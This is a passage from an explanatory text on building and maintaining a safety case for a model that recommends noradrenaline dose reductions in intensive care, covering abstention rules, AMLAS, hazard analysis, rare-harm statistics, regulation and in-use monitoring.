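The doctor may reasonably order the dose reduction that the model declined to recommend. A fall in blood pressure below 60 mmHg will be short if the nurse can stay at the bedside for 15 minutes and restore the dose when the pressure drops, but it could last much longer if the nurse is turning the other patient. The model's interval doesn't account for where the nurse is, so staff have to make this judgement.

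The default would be wrong in other situations. Suppose the patient is deteriorating and the predicted MAP at the present dose is 66, with an interval of 54 to 78. Leaving the pump alone now fails the same check as lowering the dose. If the drug is insulin and the patient's tube feed has stopped, continuing at the same rate could cause severe hypoglycaemia. A team therefore has to choose a default for each drug and state what should happen when that default fails.

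The table is one possible plan for noradrenaline. The times are illustrative, and each unit would have to set its own.

| Result of the checks | Who is told | What happens by default | When the model tries again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower dose fails and the present dose passes | The nurse, on the screen | The present dose continues for up to an hour | At the next hourly check |
| The present dose fails and a higher dose passes | The nurse, with a sound | The nurse considers the higher dose at once | 15 minutes after any change |
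| No dose passes | The nurse and the junior doctor, then the consultant if nobody responds within 10 minutes | The nurse stays with the patient and follows the unit's ordinary protocol | When the doctor has examined the patient |
| A measurement is missing | The nurse, with the name of the measurement | The ordinary protocol | When the measurement returns |
| The patient is unlike the training data | The nurse and the junior doctor, once | The ordinary protocol, without the model | Only if the reason no longer applies |

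Writing the plan down also makes the system predictable. In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, data scientists named predictability and transparency among the conditions for using AI to support intensive care staff. A nurse who knows that the model will check again at 04:00 can plan other work around that time.

The timing of the next attempt affects safety as well as convenience. In the example, the predicted MAP after the cut is 70 mmHg, and it would have to reach about 71.8 for the whole interval to lie above 60. Suppose measurement errors make the prediction vary between checks with a standard deviation of 1 mmHg. About 4% of checks will then pass even if the patient's condition has not changed. If the model checks every five minutes and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one pass within an hour is 38%. A system that displays the first pass as a recommendation would,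 over time, replace its abstentions with recommendations because of measurement error alone.

Checking once an hour avoids most of this. If the unit wants the model to respond faster, it can require two passes in a row, which reduces the chance of a false pass within the hour to under 2%. An extra check after a real change, such as a new drug or a fluid bolus, is also reasonable. Letting nurses press "reassess" as often as they like brings the problem back, so the software should limit or at least record those requests.

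The team should rehearse the plan before using it on patients, including abstentions at night and an interval that turns out to be wrong. In Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings*, the engineer Dane Morey argues that people and AI together must be able to cope when the algorithm performs poorly. A rehearsal can randomly assign clinicians to compare two messages, or one message against having no model, and record the dose they choose, how long they take and whether they overlook a treatment. Detecting a rise in missed treatment as large as the one Jabbour and colleagues found, from 31% to 42%, would take about 300 independent decisions in each group, and more if each clinician makes several.

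## Making and maintaining the safety case

A rehearsal tests only one part of the system. Before a hospital uses the model on patients, someone has to judge whether the rehearsal, the coverage tests, the choice of danger limit and the staffing figures together show that it is safe enough. In fields such as nuclear power and railways, engineers set out that judgement in a safety case. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) quotes the English health service's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. A safety case for lowering noradrenaline in adults with septic shock on one unit therefore doesn't cover children, or a ward that measures blood pressure with a cuff.

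Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the narrower claims that support it below, and the evidence at the bottom. Each claim has a stated context, such as the unit and its patients. In Goal Structuring Notation, the usual way of drawing these trees, a diamond marks any claim the team hasn't yet supported.

### AMLAS, step by step

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine learning component. It provides a template argument for each of six stages. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a car that has to detect stop signs. For the overlap rule, the stages might go as follows:

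1. Define the scope. The team describes the component, the system around it and the setting, and lists the safety requirements that the component has to meet. One might be that at most 1% of recommendations to lower noradrenaline lead to a MAP below 60 mmHg within the hour.
2. Translate those requirements into quantities that developers can measure. In the car example, detecting a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres becomes a minimum score on a standard accuracy measure, which must also hold in rain, fog and glare. For the overlap rule, a 1% limit on harm per recommendation could become an error level of 0.5% and a recommendation rate of at least 50%, because the guaranteed bound is the first divided by the second.
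3. Specify the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Developers use one set to build the model and another for internal tests. They don't see the third, the verification set, until they have finished. Conformal prediction also needs a calibration set.
4. Train the model, keep a log of the design choices and the reasons for them, and select a candidate that passes the internal tests.
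5. Verify the model. People independent of the developers test it on the verification set.
6. Deploy it. The team lists its assumptions about the hardware, software and incoming data, tests the complete system and plans how to monitor it.

Paterson and colleagues recommend that the verification set contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases. This helps find failures, but the miss rate in such a set doesn't estimate the miss rate on the unit, and the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to it. A team needs a second verification set that represents ordinary patients.

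They also warn that a model may perform worse on the deployment hardware, for example if a lighter software library stores its weights less precisely. In the running example, the one-sided interval starts at 60.1 mmHg, so a drop of 0.2 mmHg would turn a recommendation into an abstention. The team should rerun its tests on the bedside device and count how many recommendations change.

AMLAS mainly suits supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known outcomes. It therefore suits a model that predicts MAP better than it suits the AI Clinician, although Festor and colleagues applied it to the AI Clinician. Paterson and colleagues say that defining the scope and safety requirements was a significant challenge in that work because sepsis treatment is so uncertain.

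AMLAS also covers only the machine learning component. The nurse's response to an abstention belongs in a wider safety argument, for which York has separate guidance called SACE. The Lloyd's Register Foundation describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS. Teams have used AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, which is evidence that it is practical but doesn't show that systems with an AMLAS safety case harm fewer people.

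### Jia and colleagues' sepsis case

Jia and colleagues developed part of a safety case for a reinforcement learning model that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. They began with the clinical workflow, in which a doctor chooses a dose, sees the model's recommendation and then makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drug.

Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers examined this workflow with SHARD, a method that applies guidewords such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect" to each step. They found six hazards in giving vasopressors and analysed one of them, a sudden change of dose, in detail. Because noradrenaline acts within minutes, a sharp reduction can cause acute low blood pressure, and a sharp increase can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heart rhythm.

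The analysis identified 19 possible causes. Some were unrelated to the model, such as a kinked line or a nurse's calculation error. Others involved the wrong patient's data, or a doctor accepting bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Five concerned the model's design, and the team wrote a requirement for each. The team's overall requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be "close to clinician practice".

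Jia and colleagues counted a change as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 µg/kg/min in one step. They then tested an existing model on 2,160 patients and found that it often failed. They made two changes to the design. The model now received the relative change from the previous dose as an input, and its training included the penalty

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

which is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows for larger ones. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts.

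| Who chose the doses | Patients with at least one sudden change |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Redesigned model | 170 (8%) |

Jia and colleagues conclude that the redesigned model meets the requirement. That conclusion is generous, because the model's rate is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and they never said how close the two had to be. They also redesigned the model after seeing how the original did on the test patients, then tested the new version on the same patients.

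The threshold also misses some large dose increases. The model chooses among five vasopressor levels, with median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min. Going from no drug to the highest level counts as sudden. Going from 0.04 to 0.786 doesn't, because the change is only 0.746, although it would hardly be safer for the patient.

In the resulting safety case, Jia and colleagues claim that the risk of giving fluid and vasopressors in sepsis is controlled. They rely on six barriers against the hazard of sudden vasopressor changes: the clinicians and their training, the infusion pump and its alarm, the model's design, the choice of training patients, the test results, and information on which measurements influence the model most. They mark the branches for fluid and for the other vasopressor hazards as unfinished. No patient received the model's recommendations, and Jia and colleagues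 present the work as preparation for a pilot study.

### What transfers to an abstention rule

The hazard analysis transfers well. A team can apply the same guidewords to the abstention itself, as in these invented examples:

| Guideword | What goes wrong | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The model should abstain but recommends the lower dose | Someone entered the danger limit in the wrong unit |
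| Commission | The model abstains although the lower dose is safe | A faulty sensor makes the pressure look erratic |
| Early | The model checks before the last dose change has taken effect | The timer ignores changes made at the pump |
| Late | The message appears after the nurse has lowered the dose | The data feed is slow |
| Incorrect | The message refers to another dose or patient | Two patients have swapped beds |

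Asking clinicians to choose a dose before they see the model's output may also help. They would already have a plan if the model abstained, which might prevent some of the missed treatments that Jabbour and colleagues found after deferrals. The unit could then measure how often an abstention changes the plan. But recording a dose takes time, and with twenty decisions a day for each patient, staff might start entering the current dose out of habit.

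The penalty doesn't transfer because, like the one used to retrain the AI Clinician, it discourages unsafe recommendations without blocking them.

Festor and colleagues distinguish safety constraints that inhibit an action to keep a patient out of an unsafe state from those that correct an action to bring the patient back to a safe one. Abstention can only inhibit an action, so the safety case needs a separate argument about who will treat a patient whose blood pressure is already too low, and how soon.

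### A worked argument

Suppose a unit wants to use the model to advise on lowering noradrenaline in adults with septic shock. The main claim in its safety case is that using the model will not increase dangerous falls in blood pressure or unnecessary use of noradrenaline compared with current practice. Five narrower claims support this one.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
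| The dangerous range covers the hazard | Clinicians' review of the notes of patients who crossed the limit, and tests with neighbouring limits | Patients come to harm at pressures that the rule treats as safe |
| The intervals hold in the intended patients | Misses below the lower end, by group and dose, in patients who received the recommended dose | In one group, 10% of outcomes fall below a lower end that should allow 2.5% |
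| The software applies the rule correctly | Test cases with known answers, and recorded cases replayed on the bedside device | The software recommends a dose whose interval includes dangerous values |
| The abstention rate is workable | Counts by hour and shift from silent running | The model abstains more often at night than the doctor on duty can handle |
| The fallback is safe | Rehearsals, then patients' outcomes after real abstentions | Staff miss more treatments after an abstention than they do without the model |

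A single counterexample disproves the third claim, because the software either applies the rule or doesn't. To test the second claim, the team has to count misses across many predictions, because the intervals are supposed to miss sometimes and a single miss is only weak evidence against the claim.

The software tests should concentrate on unusual inputs. If the lower limit is 60 mmHg, the software must abstain when the interval is 59.96 to 80 mmHg, even if the display rounds the lower end to 60. It must also abstain when the interval is empty or infinite, or when the prediction is missing. A unit error is more dangerous because it can disable the rule without producing an error message. If someone enters the limit as 8, its value in kPa, while the monitor reports pressure in mmHg, almost every interval will pass.

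The claims also affect each other. Raising the limit from 60 to 65 mmHg strengthens the first claim, but the model will then abstain more often, which weakens the fourth. Doctors who review more abstentions will take longer over each patient, which weakens the fifth. The same people should therefore review all five claims together, and repeat the review whenever any claim changes. Asking someone outside the team to look for evidence against each claim also helps, since developers naturally collect evidence in favour.

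### Applying an average to one patient

The evidence for the second claim consists of averages. Suppose 4 in 1,000 past recommendations led to a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If staff know nothing relevant about a patient beyond what the model used, 0.4% is a reasonable estimate of that patient's risk. But suppose the nurse remembers that this patient's pressure collapsed the last two times someone lowered the dose, and the model doesn't use that history. The patient's risk is much higher than 0.4%, even though the average is correct.

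An average can therefore support a claim about a policy, such as "if this unit follows the model's recommendations, about 4 in 1,000 will lead to a dangerous fall". It supports a claim about one patient only if nothing else known about that patient distinguishes them from the others. Reporting the rate by group reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because patients in the same group can still differ in ways that affect their risk.

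The safety case should make its claim about the policy and state that it relies on staff to notice exceptions. That reliance needs its own evidence, because doctors in the simulated intensive care room didn't stop every unsafe recommendation, even though the doses were extreme.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

An error level is easier to accept as a percentage than as a number of events. The unit described earlier, with ten patients on noradrenaline, makes 200 decisions a day, or 73,000 a year. With a one-sided error level of 2.5%, the guarantee allows up to 1,825 recommendations a year that end in a dangerous fall. If the harm curve in the earlier example were accurate, the actual number would be about 146. Whoever approves the system should see both figures, because the first is the guaranteed limit and the second depends on the model's risk estimates being right.

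The developer can report the risk but has an interest in the system's approval. Jia and colleagues' workflow leaves the final decision to an accountable doctor, which makes sense for the dose but less sense for the error level, because the junior doctor on duty at 03:00 didn't choose that level and can't judge it from one patient. The hospital exposes its patients to the risk, so a named senior person there should accept it in writing, after consulting clinicians and someone who can speak for patients. The acceptance should expire after a fixed period, such as a year.

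Paterson and colleagues suggest deciding how many missed stop signs are acceptable by comparing the self-driving car with a careful and competent human driver. In intensive care, the equivalent benchmark is how often blood pressure falls below 60 mmHg after the unit's own staff lower the dose in similar patients, with a separate comparison for each patient group.

### Showing that a rare harm is rare

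If a harm follows a proportion p of recommendations, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the upper 95% bound on the true rate when the harm occurred in none of the n cases. The bound is higher if the harm occurred at least once.

| Events seen in n cases | Upper 95% bound | Cases needed to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
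| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

A busy unit could collect 3,000 recommendations in a month, but they would not be independent. If they came from 50 patients, with 60 each and a correlation of 0.3 between records from the same patient, the clustering formula used for calibration records would make them equivalent to about 160 independent recommendations. The upper bound would then be roughly 1.9%, nearly 20 times the 1 in 1,000 the team hoped to show.

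The rate of severe falls can't be calculated from the rate of mild ones, because the normal distribution describes ordinary variation and doesn't account for emergencies. In the running example, 40 mmHg is five standard deviations below the predicted 70, and a normal distribution puts only about 3 in 10 million patients that low. A disconnected line or sudden bleeding could cause such a fall far more often than that.

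Pooling data from several hospitals would help, provided they use the same version of the model. A team can also test the safeguards that keep a fall in blood pressure from causing injury. Suppose the safety case relies on a nurse restoring the dose within ten minutes of an alarm. The unit can check that response after every sudden fall in pressure in patients on noradrenaline, including those who never received a recommendation. If the response was fast enough in all of 60 independent falls, the failure rate is probably below 5%. A fast response limits the harm the model's mistakes can do, but it doesn't show that the model is safe.

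### Accepting a weaker model because it abstains

Abstention can make a poor model look acceptable. Suppose a hospital allows dangerous falls after at most 1% of recommendations and tests two models on the same 1,000 proposals. Model A recommends the lower dose 500 times, with 2 falls. Model B recommends it 150 times, with 1 fall. Their rates are 0.4% and 0.7%, so both pass.

Model B, however, leaves 350 more decisions to the clinicians. If dangerous falls follow 2% of the clinicians' decisions, the totals are 12 falls with model A and 18 with model B. If the clinicians' rate is 8%, the totals are 42 and 69.

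Accepting the weaker model isn't always a mistake. In the earlier example, a model that never abstained led to 48 falls, so model B is better than that model when the clinicians' rate is 2%, but not when it is 8%. To avoid the mistake of judging a model only by the recommendations it makes, a hospital can set a minimum recommendation rate before testing, ask the developer for results with abstention switched off, and compare the model with a simple written protocol.

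The claim that approval committees relax their standards for a model that abstains is a conjecture. The experiments on abstention have studied how clinicians and members of the public respond, and a committee might react differently.

### Current regulations

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress excluded some decision support software in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement without directing it. The professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation.

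A noradrenaline model would probably fail at least two of these criteria. The FDA treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern when software uses them to detect deterioration, and hourly MAP readings seem no different. It also considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. However, software that interprets a daily blood panel and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can avoid regulation as a device.

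The FDA revised this guidance twice in January 2026. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the 6 January version replaced one from 2022. It removed most of the wording under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion, but the National Law Review pointed out that at least one such statement remained, perhaps by oversight. The 29 January version corrected this. The change probably makes no difference to a model that advises on vasopressors, because time-critical software still fails the fourth criterion.

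The FDA's guidance, which isn't legally binding, doesn't mention abstention. Declining some decisions wouldn't exempt a model, because its intended use stays the same. The FDA's definition of automation bias includes errors of omission, when someone fails to act because nothing prompted them, and this could happen after an abstention. The FDA also recommends showing users any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs, which are among the reasons a model might abstain.

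If the software adjusted the pump itself, the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) would apply. It covers design, laboratory and animal testing, and labelling. It also includes a fallback mode, which RegDesk, a regulatory information service, describes as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. Abstention is not a fault and may happen 50 times a day, so a fallback meant for rare breakdowns may not be adequate.

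In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies software by the harm that a decision based on it could cause. Software that informs treatment decisions is in the highest risk class if those decisions could lead to death or irreversible deterioration, as decisions about vasopressor doses could. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for medical devices that contain AI and need an outside assessment before sale. These duties include oversight by people who are aware of automation bias and can disregard the system's output. The Act originally applied them from August 2027, but the EU has since revised its dates for high-risk systems, so developers should take the deadline from the amended text. Neither law has a specific rule on when a model should abstain.

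In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. In 2021, Jia and colleagues reported that both required a safety case, but argued that the standards assumed conventional programming and didn't suit software that learns from data. The health service has since published supplementary guidance on using AMLAS. The two standards deal with clinical risk in general, so an abstention rule would appear in the safety case as one way to control a hazard, with its own evidence.

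### Monitoring the model in use

Approval rests on evidence about past patients, so the hospital has to keep checking that the five claims remain true. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring compares the model's performance with its safety requirements while it runs, and can switch to another mode if the model fails them. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the organisation or in medical knowledge that make the requirements out of date.

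In one cited example, a new hazard in a prostate cancer system emerged only when the system was in use. The system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue, so the team revisited its hazard analysis. A noradrenaline model would need a similar review if, for example, a new guideline lowered the target blood pressure for some patients.

The triggers in this table are illustrative.

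| What to monitor | How to count it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on the dangerous side | MAP below the lower end of the interval for the dose that staff gave, using one random decision per patient | Review at 16 in 400 patients, suspend at 20 |
| Harm after recommendations | Every MAP below 60 mmHg within an hour of a recommendation that staff followed | Review each case, and suspend if the advice contributed to a serious injury |
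| Abstentions | Rate and waiting time by patient group, shift and reason | Any group's rate rises by half, or its average wait exceeds an hour |
| Overrides | Recommendations that staff reject, with the reason and the MAP that followed | The rate doubles or falls close to zero |
| Missing outcomes | Decisions with no MAP recorded in the next hour | More than 5% |

The first row is based on an expected 2.5% of outcomes, or 10 in 400, falling below the lower end of the interval. If the intervals are accurate, chance alone will produce 16 or more misses just under 5% of the time, and 20 or more about 0.3% of the time. A group of hospitals with 400 suitable patients a month would have a false alarm about once every two years. If the true miss rate doubled to 5%, the group would have about an 85% chance of starting a review within the first month. One small unit might need a year to collect 400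 patients, so hospitals have a good reason to share their counts.

As in silent running, the software should calculate a prediction interval for whatever dose staff give, even if it abstained or staff overrode its recommendation. The hospital should also count misses, meaning outcomes outside the interval, separately for recommended doses, because they may be more common there.

Overrides are hard to interpret without outcomes. Nurses followed 99.5% of STAR's insulin recommendations in the analysed episodes, which could mean the advice was good or nobody was checking it. If patients do better when staff reject the advice, the model is missing something the staff can see. If patients do worse, the unit may need to explain the model better. Staff override for a reason, so this comparison can only suggest what to investigate.

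Any senior nurse or doctor on duty should be able to suspend the model without asking permission, but restarting it should require a review. Suspending the model means abstaining for every patient, so the unit that planned for 50 abstentions a day also needs a staffing plan for making all 200 decisions without the model. If the problem affects only one group, such as patients with liver disease, the unit can suspend the model for that group alone.

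### Recalibrating under control

When more outcomes fall outside their prediction intervals, the obvious fix is to recalibrate the intervals on recent patients. Recalibration changes which patients receive a recommendation, so the hospital should treat it like a change to a drug protocol. The team decides in advance how many new patients to use for calibration, calculates the new interval width, and runs the new version alongside the old one without displaying its recommendations. Clinicians then read the notes of a sample of patients for whom the two versions disagree.

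Suppose the lower end of the interval moves from 10 mmHg below the prediction to 12 mmHg below it. A patient now needs a predicted MAP of at least 72 mmHg, up from 70, to receive a recommendation. The intervals may be accurate again, but the abstention rate may no longer be workable, so the team has to recheck the fourth and fifth claims as well as the second.

Recalibrating to narrow the intervals needs more caution than recalibrating to widen them. If staff have learned to restore the dose quickly after a recommended cut, the recorded pressures will look better than they would have without that response. Narrower intervals based on those pressures will lead the system to recommend cuts for patients who depend on staff restoring the dose quickly. The hospital could require stronger evidence for narrowing the intervals than for widening them.

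Some teams will prefer software that adjusts the error level automatically after each outcome. The safety case can allow this within limits, for example between 1% and 2.5%, and require a person to approve any level outside them. Changing the danger limit, the list of drugs or the type of patient alters the claims in the safety case, so the hospital should review the whole argument first.

The system should store each recommendation and abstention with the model version, prediction interval and limit that produced it. Without that record, nobody can tell which version led to a harmful dose, or how many of the past 3,000 uneventful recommendations count as evidence for the current version.
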